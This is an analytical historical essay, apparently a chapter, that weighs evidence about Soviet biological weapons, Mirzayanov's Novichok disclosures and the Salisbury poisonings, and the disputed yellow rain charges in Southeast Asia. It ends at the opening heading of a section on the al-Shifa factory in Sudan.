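Western agencies had suspected for years that the programme existed. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a booklet from the 1980s, accused Moscow of maintaining an offensive programme in violation of the treaty. In the same sentence it accused the Soviets of supplying toxins to their allies in Southeast Asia, a much more doubtful charge. The agencies had largely missed the civilian half of the programme. The American questions in a State Department (1989) cable to Moscow concerned the Sverdlovsk facility and other military biological activities.

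American scientists came closer to the programme's civilian half without realising it. On 6 October 1989, about three weeks before Pasechnik defected, a delegation led by the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg visited Moscow's Shemyakin Institute to discuss the control of biological weapons with Soviet colleagues (National Academy of Sciences minutes, 1989). Ovchinnikov had directed the institute, and one of his successors later named it among the five Academy institutes that had carried out the government's secret decrees on military biology, though he called the work "biosecurity".

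Davis blames the failure on what he calls "nuclear blindness", the belief that only the size of the explosion matters. After the American programme ended and the treaty came into being, governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and moved their experts to other work or let them retire. In 1979, the year of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, a senior British official still described the threat of biological weapons as nebulous. Davis was one of the specialists whom the defectors vindicated, so he is likely to judge his superiors harshly. Still, his explanation fits the record, because a cover story only had to withstand casual interest when few people were looking.

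Soviet secrecy was also much of the reason Western agencies knew so little about the programme. It was more secret than the nuclear programme, and few people even inside the Soviet government had the special clearance for it. Satellites could photograph a Biopreparat building, but analysts could hardly tell from the images whether it was a weapons laboratory or a vaccine laboratory. Until 1989 the agencies had no source who could tell them what went on inside.

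### The limits of what the defectors knew

Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance for the highest decisions. Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed many of its former scientists about how the army meant to use the weapons, and got only educated guesses based on conversations with military colleagues. Many of the scientists thought China was the intended target. No one from the Ministry of Defence has given an honest public account.

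Alibek's best-known disputed claim is that the Soviet Union decided to arm the SS-18, an intercontinental missile, with disease agents. He says a general announced the decision, made "at the highest levels", at a meeting at army headquarters in 1988. By his account, he then calculated how long it would take to produce enough anthrax, and later meetings discussed New York, Chicago and other American cities as targets. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had such a warhead. The only delivery systems Leitenberg could confirm were sprayers and bombs for medium-range aircraft, and those aircraft could not have reached any part of the United States except Alaska.

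Davis appears to support Alibek, but their accounts do not fit together well. Davis writes that missiles with multiple plague warheads were ready for launch before 1985, while Alibek says that nobody had considered the SS-18 for this purpose before the 1988 meeting and that missiles with several warheads had been too hard to supply. Even if Alibek remembers the meeting perfectly, he was a direct witness to a plan, not a weapon. By his own account, Biopreparat paid little attention to the details of deployment.

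Alibek's claims about advanced hybrid viruses, made by combining genetic material from different viruses, are also in doubt. He complained that some of the best Western scientists he met thought it impossible to turn genetically altered viruses into reliable weapons. Davis considered the Soviet genetic work very successful. Leitenberg concluded that the weapons in stock in 1990 still contained strains that had not been genetically modified. These positions are compatible if the hybrids were research projects that never became weapons. That is probably the safest reading, but public evidence does not show how far the projects got. Publishing the proof might itself be dangerous, so the question could remain publicly unresolved even if someone knows the answer.

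Alibek also warned that the Soviet knowledge had spread to rogue regimes and terrorist groups. Leitenberg found that almost none had.

It is harder to establish whether Russia continued the work after Yeltsin's ban. In August 1992 the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and the acting US secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, wrote privately to their Russian counterpart that parts of the programme were continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge. Their letter, which Urban obtained, mentioned work on a strain of plague resistant to 16 antibiotics. Such a specific detail suggests a new source inside the programme, but outsiders could not check the claim from the letter.

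When Urban visited Pasechnik's old institute that December, the new director denied that the institute had ever been directly involved in making biological weapons, even though Moscow had already admitted its role. Another scientist there whispered that the director should not be believed. Russia's deputy foreign minister told Urban that his ministry had no better information. He said that when the ministry asked Biopreparat's people, they answered no. "So what can we do?" he asked.

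A three-way agreement in September 1992 was supposed to give Britain and the United States access to suspected sites in Russia. By April 1994 their experts had visited five non-military sites, according to Hansard (1994). A later answer in Hansard gave the number as four and withheld further details, so the number of inspections is uncertain. Talks on access to the military laboratories continued until they collapsed in 1996. Western funding to convert Biopreparat's institutes to civilian work was more effective because it regularly brought foreigners into them, and Leitenberg is satisfied that the institutes moved to legitimate research and business.

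The three main military institutes, at Kirov, Yekaterinburg and Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk), never opened to outsiders. Zilinskas fears that they could become the basis of a new programme, and he points to a 2012 article in which Vladimir Putin listed "genetic" weapons among those of the future. But he concedes that outsiders cannot know what the institutes have done since the early 1990s. Alibek's testimony doesn't settle this, because he left in 1992 and the army had never told him all its plans.

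## Mirzayanov and the Novichok nerve agents

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the main Soviet institute for chemical weapons, told his story to Moscow newspapers while still living in the city, whereas Pasechnik and Alibek told theirs privately to Western intelligence officers. In 1991 and 1992 he revealed that the institute had secretly developed a new group of nerve agents, poisons that can quickly stop a person's breathing, called Novichoks, from the Russian for "newcomer". The authorities jailed him twice for revealing state secrets and then dropped the case. The public had no physical proof that he was right until 2018, when someone used a Novichok to poison a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury.

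### The disclosures

Mirzayanov worked at the institute, known as GosNIIOKhT, from 1965 until January 1992. He ended as head of its department for countering foreign technical intelligence, according to the British public inquiry's *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025). He described the job as purely technical. His department monitored the institute's emissions and waste water, which a foreign service might have used to work out what the chemists were making. This gave him direct access to traces of the secret programme, code-named Foliant. In his memoirs, he also describes watching a test of one of the programme's early substances, according to Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia's Novichok 'conspiracy'*.

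His first article appeared in the newspaper Kuranty on 10 October 1991, and the security service did not react. On 20 September 1992 he published another in Moscow News with Lev Fyodorov, a chemist worried about pollution from the weapons plants. Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Arms Control* (1992), a US government collection of translated press reports, records their claims that the institute had developed a poison that surpassed VX, a nerve agent in the American arsenal, and that a plant had made an industrial batch of it. They also said that a new binary weapon, whose ingredients stay apart until use, had been field-tested in early 1992 on the Ustyurt plateau in Uzbekistan. In a later article, the two men wrote that Mikhail Gorbachev had secretly awarded Lenin Prizes for this work in April 1991, four years after promising to stop production.

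Fyodorov had no access to secret material and said he had joined in so that people across Russia would hear Mirzayanov. His signature was therefore not independent corroboration. Vladimir Uglev, a former assistant to the developer of the Novichoks, provided better support when he also went public, because he had direct access himself and could have contradicted Mirzayanov.

The day before the Moscow News article appeared, Mirzayanov and Fyodorov visited the Moscow office of the Baltimore Sun, an American newspaper. Its correspondent, Will Englund, recalled in the NZ Herald that they hoped publicity in the West would give them some protection. Englund's article of 18 October named Foliant and Novichok. Two days later, an official signed the order for Mirzayanov's arrest.

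### The prosecution as evidence

On 22 October 1992, officers of the Security Ministry, the successor to the KGB's internal security arm, took Mirzayanov's front door off its hinges and drove him to Lefortovo prison. A court released him after 11 days, but the investigation continued. The Christian Science Monitor's *Trial of Scientist Raises Doubts About Russian Freedoms* reported that his closed trial began in January 1994 and adjourned after half an hour because a judge and Mirzayanov's lawyer were ill. The authorities then jailed him again for refusing to take part in a trial he considered unconstitutional. On 11 March the chief prosecutor dropped all charges. In *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas*, Senator Moynihan (1994) welcomed the news in the US Senate and reprinted an article by the journalist David Wise, who gave Western pressure much of the credit.

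Officials charged Mirzayanov with revealing state secrets, which makes little sense unless at least part of what he revealed was true. A writer in the newspaper Trud drew this conclusion within a week of the arrest. Leonid Syukasev, the official overseeing the case, then told the newspaper Izvestia it was "beyond argument" that the facts Mirzayanov had published were on a list of state secrets. Suppose officials would bring such a charge in 30% of cases where the story was basically true and in 3% where someone had made it up. The likelihood ratio would be 10, and a reader who had given the story a 20% chance should raise that to about 71%.

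But Syukasev would not say which facts were secret. They might have been the existence of the work, its location, the formula or the effects of the poison. Investigators said unofficially that Mirzayanov's offence was naming the site. This seriously limits what the prosecution can confirm, because the institute was so secret that even saying where one worked counted as a breach, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). The prosecution was therefore strong evidence of secret chemical weapons work, but weak evidence of how powerful the new agent was or how much of it existed.

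Officials had other reasons to prosecute him. The article had harshly criticised Anatoly Kuntsevich, a general who now chaired the president's committee on chemical disarmament, and Trud suggested that Kuntsevich might have pushed for the arrest. The Moscow Times' *Scientists Arrested for Article* repeated Kuranty's suggestion that the government was embarrassed, since President Yeltsin had said in January that Russia was complying with an arms control agreement. Either motive could have led to a prosecution over an exaggerated story, though probably not over a completely invented one.

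The case against Mirzayanov had a poor legal basis, so its collapse was not evidence against him. Wise reported that chemical weapons were not on the list of state secrets when Mirzayanov was arrested, and that the prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, added them retroactively in March 1993. Wise's account contradicts Syukasev's. If Wise was right, the government changed its list to punish the disclosure, which is hard to explain if there was nothing to disclose.

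The official denials were also narrower than they sounded. Kuntsevich said that Russia was keeping its promise not to produce chemical weapons, and that no agreement banned research and testing. A colleague denied that the army was adding to its stocks. Neither man denied that the new agent existed. The Independent reported in 1994 that Mirzayanov's claims "have never been denied", which was slightly overstated but true of his claim that the agent existed.

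The officials' legal position had some merit. A 1990 agreement with the United States to stop production was still unratified, and the Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until January 1993. Secret work on Novichoks in 1992 broke promises by Gorbachev and Yeltsin but violated no treaty in force.

### Publishing and its cost

Mirzayanov's disclosures left him without a job and facing a charge that carried two to eight years in prison. He, his wife and their two young children lived on small grants from human rights organisations. Investigators also interrogated Englund at Lefortovo in 1993, according to NDTV's *What a Brave Russian Scientist Told Me About Novichok* (2018).

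A disclosure that harms the person making it is a sign of sincerity, because a liar usually has less reason to accept the harm. But this is only true if the person expected the harm. Mirzayanov had already lost his job when he published the second article. His visit to the Baltimore Sun suggests that he expected to go to prison, even though the security service had ignored the first article. Resentment at losing his job doesn't fully explain his disclosures, because he published the first article while he still worked at the institute. He told Wise that he had come to see himself as "engaged in a criminal enterprise".

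Sincerity is not enough, because people can also suffer for sincere mistakes. Mirzayanov deserved belief because he was sincere and had direct access. He also showed some restraint, telling Wise that the institute had not developed Novichok in large quantities.

An insider whom a foreign service debriefs in secret often depends on the hosts for a home and an income, and so has a reason to tell them what they want to hear. Outsiders can't question the source, and may never learn what the source was unsure about. Mirzayanov's claims, by contrast, were public, and they included dates, a test site and secret prizes that former colleagues could dispute.

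Secret debriefing also has advantages. Intelligence officers can ask for technical details that would be dangerous to print, and compare the answers with satellite images and other reports. In 1992 Mirzayanov denied having given away any formulas, but his 2008 memoir contained technical details, as the Russian state news agency TASS later pointed out.

### A quarter of a century without public proof

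Negotiators in Geneva had agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention less than two weeks before the Moscow News article appeared. The convention's schedules list chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. Novichoks were not listed, as Mirzayanov and Fyodorov pointed out that October. Mirzayanov later argued that Russia had kept the agents secret so that negotiators would not list them. Unlisted poisons were still illegal as weapons, but the schedules did not direct inspectors to look for them. Russia joined the convention in November 1997 and declared no Novichoks.

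Western governments said little in public. During the trial, the American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, came close to endorsing the claims when he objected to the prosecution of someone "for telling the truth". *The Skripal case*, McLeish's review of the Salisbury affair, reports that the Washington Times wrote about the agents when the US Senate debated the convention in 1997, and claimed to quote a classified Pentagon digest. That leak suggests that the US government had its own information, but readers had no way to check it.

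The State Department later instructed American diplomats attending an export-control meeting to "express a lack of familiarity with the issue" if anyone raised Mirzayanov's memoir, and to quietly discourage discussion. Moon of Alabama's blog post *Various Secrecy Issues* (2011) quotes the leaked cable containing these instructions. The most charitable explanation is that officials saw the book as an information hazard and did not want to advertise it. Their silence also left Mirzayanov without official support and gave other governments less reason to update the treaty.

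Reliable public information on the agents was still scarce in 2018, and McLeish writes that much of it came from former members of the Soviet programme, especially Mirzayanov. That May, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, had to ask member states for information on new types of nerve agents.

### The Salisbury samples

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer whom Russia had convicted of treason and then released to Britain in a 2010 prisoner exchange. A police officer, Nick Bailey, also fell ill. Scientists at Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down identified the poison, and on 12 March the prime minister, Theresa May, told Parliament that it was a Novichok.

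Britain was now the accuser, so the identification needed an independent check. An OPCW team visited Salisbury later that month and took its own samples. According to OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), the team checked the three patients against official photo identification, drew their blood, and collected material from contaminated places, keeping a full chain of custody. It also took portions of the British samples for comparison. The OPCW told its members that staff sealed its samples and later divided them in front of a British expert, who received a share. OPCW's *Incident in Salisbury UK* (2018) reports that four laboratories did the analysis. They confirmed the British identification and found that the poison was very pure.

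Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, tried to cast doubt on the results. He said a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, BZ, and claimed to be quoting its report. He also said that NATO armies had used BZ and that it fitted the patients' symptoms better. The head of the OPCW replied that his own laboratory had prepared a control sample containing a chemical used to make BZ, as a routine check on the analysts' work. The Swiss delegation added that its laboratory would not have worded its report the way Lavrov quoted it.

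The published summary does not name the poison. Its name and structure are in a classified report that any member state can read, including Russia, the accused state. The public therefore still relies on governments for part of the identification, but Russia and its allies are among those governments and had strong reason to expose any error.

At the end of June the same poison sickened Dawn Sturgess and her partner, Charlie Rowley, in the nearby town of Amesbury. Sturgess died on 8 July. This time the investigators had a small bottle from Rowley's flat, and the OPCW's laboratories found that its contents were 97–98% pure.

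In November 2019 the convention's members added the Novichoks to Schedule 1, which brought them under the convention's declaration and verification rules. *Chemical and biological security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the new entries as two large families of Novichoks, one other Novichok and some unrelated agents. The change closed the gap that Mirzayanov and Fyodorov had pointed out 27 years earlier, but listing an agent does not establish who made a weapon.

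### Who made the poison, and who ordered its use

The laboratory results confirmed that Novichoks exist but did not prove that the poison in Salisbury came from Russia. A Russian defence ministry chemist told the OPCW that any modern laboratory with suitable equipment and staff could make such substances from the published literature. Mirzayanov's memoir was part of that literature, so its publication had made the Salisbury samples slightly weaker evidence of Russian origin. Hughes accepted that a well-equipped laboratory might be able to make the agent, but thought that making it safely and to such purity would be very difficult without a state's facilities.

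Russia weakened its case with an overly broad denial in September 2018, when its ambassador to the UN said that Russia had "never developed, produced or stockpiled" the chemicals the West called Novichok. This is hard to reconcile with the prosecution of Mirzayanov, or with an April 1993 letter, cited by the Russian investigative outlet Proekt, in which the General Staff accused him of damaging the country's defence with his disclosures.

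Hughes found "no reason to doubt" what Mirzayanov, Uglev and Fyodorov had made public. He was sure beyond reasonable doubt that Russia had Novichoks from 1997 until at least 2018 and that its declaration under the convention was incomplete. Russia was therefore breaking the convention, which had not been in force in 1992. Hughes relied partly on evidence he heard in closed session and on a letter from the British national security adviser about Russia making and storing small quantities in the 2000s. The core of Mirzayanov's claim is therefore confirmed, but the public evidence of recent production is weaker than the evidence that the agents exist.

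Establishing who was responsible for the attack took a separate investigation. In March 2018, May had allowed for two explanations: either the Russian state had carried out the attack or it had lost control of the poison. The police then traced two Russian military intelligence officers travelling as Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov. The two men had visited the area around Skripal's house several times over two days and flown to Moscow on the evening of the poisoning. Hughes was sure that they had put the poison on Skripal's front door handle and left the bottle behind. The OPCW could not say whether the samples from Salisbury and Amesbury came from the same batch, but longer British tests showed that they very likely did.

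Hughes also concluded that President Vladimir Putin must have approved the attack. His published reasons are that access to Novichok was probably very restricted, that Skripal had a presidential pardon, and that Russian officials would hardly risk an assassination abroad without permission from the top. These are good reasons, but they are inferences about how the Russian state works, and their main support in open session came from a senior British Foreign Office official. Russia took no part in the inquiry, and Hughes put a fuller discussion of its motives in a section of his report that the public cannot read.

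## Yellow rain in Southeast Asia

Laboratory samples confirmed that Novichoks exist, but in the earlier dispute over "yellow rain", one laboratory's positive results led the United States to make a charge that other laboratories could not support. On 13 September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, announced in West Berlin that his government had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia, and he accused the Soviet Union of supplying the poisons (Tucker, 2001, *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*). The alleged poisons were trichothecenes, which moulds make and which have caused natural outbreaks of disease. Using them as weapons would have breached the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans chemical and biological warfare.

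Most of the alleged victims were Hmong, a people from the highlands of Laos. The CIA began recruiting Hmong soldiers in 1960 to fight the communists, and after the Americans left in 1975, Lao and Vietnamese forces attacked Hmong villages. Tens of thousands of Hmong fled to camps in Thailand, where many described aircraft dropping a gas or powder, most often yellow, that fell like rain. The Khmer Rouge made similar claims after a Vietnamese invasion drove them from power in Cambodia.

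Haig (1982) made the full charge in March 1982. He told Congress in *Chemical Warfare in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan* that Lao and Vietnamese forces under Soviet supervision were killing people with trichothecenes and other agents, and that Soviet troops were using nerve agents and other chemicals in Afghanistan. He counted 6,504 deaths in Laos, 981 in Cambodia and 3,042 in Afghanistan. The next day Beecher (1982) reported the total in the *Boston Globe* as more than 10,000. Haig's counts came mainly from people who said they had seen or heard of attacks. One report accounted for 2,000 of the Afghan deaths, and Haig acknowledged in a footnote that it might have combined several incidents.

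Haig called it "inescapable" that the toxins came from the Soviet Union. The US Intelligence Community was also confident of its main judgements in a classified estimate on the subject, but wrote that "many uncertainties remain" about Soviet research. Haig withheld some evidence to protect informants and secret methods, but argued that any interested government or news service could have gathered most of the evidence, which made the charge easier to check than most secret-evidence claims.

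### What the refugees said

The US embassy in Bangkok first reported Hmong accounts of poison gas in September 1978, and warned Washington to treat them as "raw information". According to *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008), later interviewers were less careful. Matthew Meselson was the leading critic of the yellow rain charge, and in the 1980s he also wrongly leaned towards the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk. Julian Perry Robinson was a British chemical weapons specialist.

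In October 1979 a US Army medical team interviewed refugees who said they had witnessed or suffered an attack. Its interpreters, most of them refugees, had screened out everyone else, so the team would not have met anyone who disputed the stories. The first question on its questionnaire was "How was your health prior to this incident?", which assumed there had been an incident. The interviewers also wrote down exact dates, but when later investigators spoke to three Hmong families whose houses had stood ten metres apart, the families could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months.

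Those later investigators belonged to a joint State and Defense Department team that worked in Thailand from November 1983 to October 1986. They looked for people who had already given accounts and questioned them again. One man had said he saw chemical attacks on a village "with his own eyes". When the team asked how he could have done so while fighting in the distant jungle, he said others had told him about the attacks. The team also questioned a resistance leader who had lived since 1975 on the slopes of Phu Bia, the mountain around which most of the attacks in Laos had allegedly taken place. He had never experienced a chemical attack or seen any sign of one.

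The team's doctor found no clear medical evidence either. In the seven months to June 1984, the team investigated 36 suspected attacks and could not medically confirm any of them. It blamed several patients' symptoms on blast, smoke, heat or battle fatigue. In November 1985, the team told Washington that the information on the Hmong was still too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion. The US government never publicly acknowledged this finding, which became known only through declassified telegrams.

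Katz and Singer defend the refugees' testimony from before 1983, which they consider more reliable because refugees later learned that being a victim had advantages. They also found that between 1979 and 1982 more than 60% of the refugees' reports agreed with other intelligence, such as known battles and the flight paths of aircraft. This is good evidence that the Hmong were not inventing the air raids, but much weaker evidence of poison, since a report would match a flight path equally well if the aircraft had dropped ordinary bombs or smoke markers.

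Haig also relied on a Lao pilot who had defected in 1979. The pilot said he had fired rockets that burst in the air and gave off coloured smoke, and he "surmised" from his commanders' precautions that the smoke was poisonous. A US Air Force pilot who re-interviewed him thought this very unlikely. In January 1981, fourteen months before Haig presented the Lao pilot to Congress as a witness, the embassy suggested in a telegram to Washington that the rockets had scattered small metal darts.

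Evidence from the Vietnamese side was mixed. Haig cited a Vietnamese deserter who said he had watched two Soviets fire a gas weapon. But Meselson and Robinson quote a retired CIA officer who helped question hundreds of Vietnamese prisoners and defectors between 1981 and 1983, none of whom knew of anything like yellow rain. No one ever recovered an authenticated chemical munition, although refugees brought out dozens of samples of the supposed poison.

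### The leaf from Cambodia

By April 1980 US agencies had already concluded that someone had almost certainly used lethal chemicals against the Hmong, although no laboratory had found a known chemical weapon in a sample. Haig reasonably explained that many such agents disappear within hours, and that refugees might walk for six weeks before they reached the border. The negative tests were therefore only weak evidence against an attack, but they were not evidence of an unusual poison either. In late 1980 analysts began looking for an unusual poison that would match the refugees' symptoms. They settled on trichothecenes, which can cause vomiting, bleeding and blisters. Haig's report compared the symptoms with the effects of other chemical weapons, but not with those of tropical disease, smoke or blast.

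The first positive test came from a leaf and stem that a Thai army officer had given to the US embassy in March 1981. Haig told Congress that the sample had been collected from the site of a chemical attack in Cambodia within 24 hours. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987), in *Yellow Rain*, found a much vaguer account. Khmer Rouge soldiers in the area had fallen ill after drinking the water, and after walking through a place with a strange, perfume-like smell. Their officials had seen no aircraft spraying and no chemical shells. A State Department doctor who examined the patients attributed their illness to malaria, other natural disease and perhaps battle fatigue.

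The chain of custody was poor. It is unclear who handled the leaf before the Thai officer did. The leaf came from territory where the Khmer Rouge were fighting, and Haig's own report mentions early signs that they had run a propaganda campaign about chemical attacks. After the embassy, the sample passed through an army laboratory, an army medical intelligence agency and a contractor before it reached the University of Minnesota. Someone had noted mould on it, which mattered a great deal because moulds produce trichothecenes.

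The Minnesota laboratory found three trichothecenes in the leaf and thought the amounts and the mixture too unusual to be natural. It also tested two other samples without knowing what they were, and found toxin in the one the army had added it to and none in the clean one. This was a useful check that the method could detect the toxin. But a single clean sample could hardly show how often the laboratory would report toxin that wasn't there, and it could not show what normally grows on leaves in Cambodia.

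Answering the second question required control samples from similar places that had not been attacked. The army agency received nine on 20 September 1981, a week after Haig said in Berlin that the toxins were "not indigenous to the region". All nine tested negative, which supported his claim, but he had made it before he had the results.

Haig's officials knew that the evidence was thin. On 4 September the US State Department's *CW Use* (1981), a secret cable to embassies, called it strong "but nonetheless preliminary" and promised more results in three to five weeks. The cable also warned that a book on yellow rain and possibly an article in Time were about to publicise the toxin theory. Sharon Watson, the army analyst who had proposed trichothecenes, and her colleagues thought it "ill-advised" to publish before further tests. Richard Burt, who was in charge of the matter at the State Department,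 wanted the administration to move quickly. He advised Haig to keep the finding from the press until the administration announced it, to get "the maximum impact from this issue". Haig spoke nine days after the cable, without waiting for the tests.

### Positive results that others could not repeat

Over the next two years the Minnesota laboratory reported trichothecenes in four more environmental samples, and in blood, urine or tissue from about 20 people. The amounts were tiny, at most 143 parts per million in environmental samples and often a few parts per billion in blood. At such levels another substance in the sample can be mistaken for the toxin, and traces left on glassware by earlier work can contaminate a clean sample. The Minnesota laboratory was at particular risk of contamination because it had worked with larger quantities of trichothecenes, publishing more than 20 papers on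 that work in the previous four years. Chemists guard against false positives by running blank samples before and after the real one, testing controls in the same way, and asking another laboratory to repeat the analysis.

Other laboratories found no trichothecenes in the samples they tested. The most informative comparison involved a yellow powder that a villager said he had scraped from a rock after an aircraft sprayed his village in March 1981. The Minnesota laboratory reported more trichothecene in it than in any other sample of yellow rain. The US Army's Chemical Systems Laboratory and Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down tested other portions of the powder and found none, though their tests should have detected a few parts per million. The army laboratory eventually tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks, and Porton Down tested about 50, along with 20 samples from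 people. All were negative, as were about 50 samples tested in Sweden and others in France.

US officials argued that the toxins had decayed before these tests. Meselson and Robinson reply that the pure toxins are stable, and that no experiment has shown them breaking down under the conditions in which the laboratories stored the samples. A Rutgers University laboratory did find trichothecenes in one sample obtained by ABC News, so Minnesota's was not the only laboratory to report them. But one positive result from a different sample does not make up for the failure to repeat Minnesota's result on the same powder.

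Most of the refugees from Laos gave blood samples weeks after the alleged attacks, because they had to walk to Thailand first. In US Army experiments on monkeys, the breakdown product the Minnesota laboratory was looking for disappeared so fast that a blood test was useful only within six hours. Positive results several weeks later are therefore hard to explain by a chemical attack, and contamination or recently eaten mouldy food fits them better.

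An April 1987 report from the US army's medical intelligence centre, cited by Meselson and Robinson, tabulated the Minnesota results and listed 24 of 146 control individuals and 40 of 142 alleged victims as positive. Katz and Singer therefore appear to be wrong when they write that all the control samples in the American investigation were negative. Taken at face value, a positive test was about 1.7 times as likely in an alleged victim (28%) as in a control (16%). Someone who had given the toxin theory a 20% chance should have raised it only to about 30%, even before allowing for differences between the two groups in diet or laboratory handling of samples. The report concluded that the blood and urine results "cannot be used as evidence" of toxin weapons, but it did not conclude that no one had used them.

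### Pollen and bees

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down examined a sample of the supposed poison under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several other countries found the same. At least 100 yellow samples from alleged attacks in Laos and Cambodia were examined, and all consisted mainly of pollen.

At a press briefing in November 1982, US officials tried to reconcile the pollen with their accusation by suggesting that the Soviets had added commercially collected pollen to the toxin so that it would form a dust that lodged in the lungs. Watson called it a "very clever mixture". But the dried spots did not tend to turn into dust. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, then found that the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia, and that no two spots contained the same mixture, even on the same leaf. These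 findings made it very unlikely that the mixture came from a Soviet factory. The grains were also empty shells, as they are after a bee has digested their contents.

Thomas Seeley, a bee expert at Yale University, recognised the description as bee faeces, but nobody knew whether Asian honeybees ever produced enough at once to look like rain. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai colleague went to Thailand to find out. Near Chiang Mai they watched large numbers of wild bees leave their nests, climb almost out of sight and release a shower that lasted several minutes and covered an acre or more with yellow spots. One shower landed on the scientists, and a drop hit Meselson on the forehead, according to Pringle's *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*. The US government team went the following month and was also caught in a shower. Hmong refugees who saw bee droppings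 on leaves repeatedly identified them as the poison.

In 1976 some villagers in the Chinese province of Jiangsu had made the same kind of mistake as the frightened refugees when they saw yellow drops fall from the sky and thought aircraft were spraying poison. Chinese scientists found pollen in the drops and no sign of illness, and they identified bees as the source. Distillations' *The Mystery of Yellow Rain* (2018) reports that two biologists found in 1989 that bees lost about 20% of their weight on the flights when they released these drops, which happened mostly on hot days. Lighter bees give off less heat, which helps keep the larvae in the nest cool.

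Meselson sent the CIA an article on the bees. John McMahon, the agency's deputy director, conceded in his reply that there was "little doubt" some of the yellow spots were bee faeces. But he said the trichothecenes in other samples, and in victims' blood and tissue, "cannot be denied". He added that several laboratories in the United States and abroad, which he did not name, had confirmed them.

This concession weakened the allegation more than McMahon allowed. The bee explanation shows that many witnesses had identified a harmless substance as the weapon. It does not account for anyone's illness, and Meselson never thought the droppings were harmful. But if aircraft had sprayed enough of something else to kill whole groups of people, it is strange that the survivors collected only droppings.

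### Two reassessments

Meselson and Robinson reviewed the public evidence in 2008 and concluded that the charge was unsustainable and that nobody had used chemical or biological weapons in Laos or Cambodia except riot-control agents such as tear gas. Meselson was defending his own discovery, so his reasoning deserves careful checking, but much of his best evidence came from US government telegrams and laboratories.

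Katz and Singer had reached a different conclusion the year before. Katz was a consultant to the State Department, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They used 8,529 pages of newly declassified documents, more than 800 published documents, and interviews with 48 experts, 20 of whom had taken part in official investigations. They compared three explanations: that someone had deliberately used chemical or toxin agents, that the events were natural, and that people had made them up out of confusion or for gain.

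In the first four of their method's seven steps, they sorted the evidence into blocks, set out these explanations and graded the blocks against them. They then arranged the blocks in a matrix for each hypothesis, chose the strongest hypothesis, and checked it against existing knowledge, the usual guidelines for inferring causes, and any definitive proof or admission. To help with the choice, they turned the grades into scores from 0 to 10. Deliberate use averaged 7.64, natural causes 5.42 and fabrication 3. They had first tried the method on Sverdlovsk, several Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of the television series Law and Order, and it gave the right answer each time.

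They concluded that someone had used "lethal chemical or toxin compounds" in Afghanistan, Laos and Cambodia, and that this broke the international conventions then in force. They could not identify the agents, the intent or the source of the attacks. They also wrote that the evidence suggested, but did not definitively prove, a link between the illnesses and exposure to a chemical or toxin, and that the original samples could not be retested because they had been destroyed.

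The bee explanation faces some good objections. It cannot account for the quarter of alleged attacks that involved no aircraft, or for the 69 alleged attacks in Afghanistan, where such bee flights are unknown. Some environmental samples that had tested positive contained no pollen. But bees do not have to explain every case for deliberate use to be rejected. Meselson and Robinson attribute the illnesses to disease, blast, smoke and riot-control agents, and the positive tests to faulty analysis.

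The scores should carry less weight than their decimals suggest. Toxicology, the evidence on which Haig had based his case, received 8 points for each of the three hypotheses, so it did not help distinguish between them. Much of the difference came from the attack data, medical records, Hmong interviews and comparisons between countries. All of these depend largely on refugees' accounts, so scoring them separately risks counting the same testimony several times. Katz and Singer gave no score to the blocks on sampling methods and the conduct of the investigation, because these favoured no hypothesis, but they considered them when weighing other blocks. Only intercepted communications and images received the full 10 points for deliberate use. They are the best reason to keep the question open, since they did not depend on refugees' memories.

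Haig's charge still counts as inflated. He said that Soviet-supplied trichothecenes had been positively identified and had helped to kill thousands. The identification rested on results that better-controlled tests failed to reproduce, and the yellow material that gave the weapon its name was bee droppings. Even Katz and Singer, who believe that attacks took place, could not say what the agent was or who supplied it. The death toll was added up from accounts that nobody had properly checked. Meselson and Robinson add that later inquiries into the Soviet biological weapons programme found no evidence that it included trichothecenes.

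The narrower claim, that someone used a lethal chemical, remains unresolved. It is weakest for Laos and Cambodia, where the American team investigated for three years. Afghanistan is harder to judge because the same team spent only two weeks on it, working in Pakistan in October 1985, and reached no scientific conclusion. Katz and Singer thought that a former Soviet or Vietnamese officer might know the answer, and that the dispute would probably never end without such testimony. The United States has never withdrawn the charge.

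## The soil sample from the al-Shifa factory in Sudan

The case for yellow rain weakened when other laboratories tested portions of the same material and found no toxin. No outside laboratory ever tested the soil sample that the United States cited to justify destroying the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. On 20 August 1998 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at the factory and at camps in Afghanistan linked to al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's terrorist network. Thirteen days earlier al-Qaeda had bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. American officials said the factory made an ingredient for nerve gas and had ties to bin Laden and Iraq. Their main physical evidence was the one soil sample, which they revealed only after the attack.

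### What officials claimed

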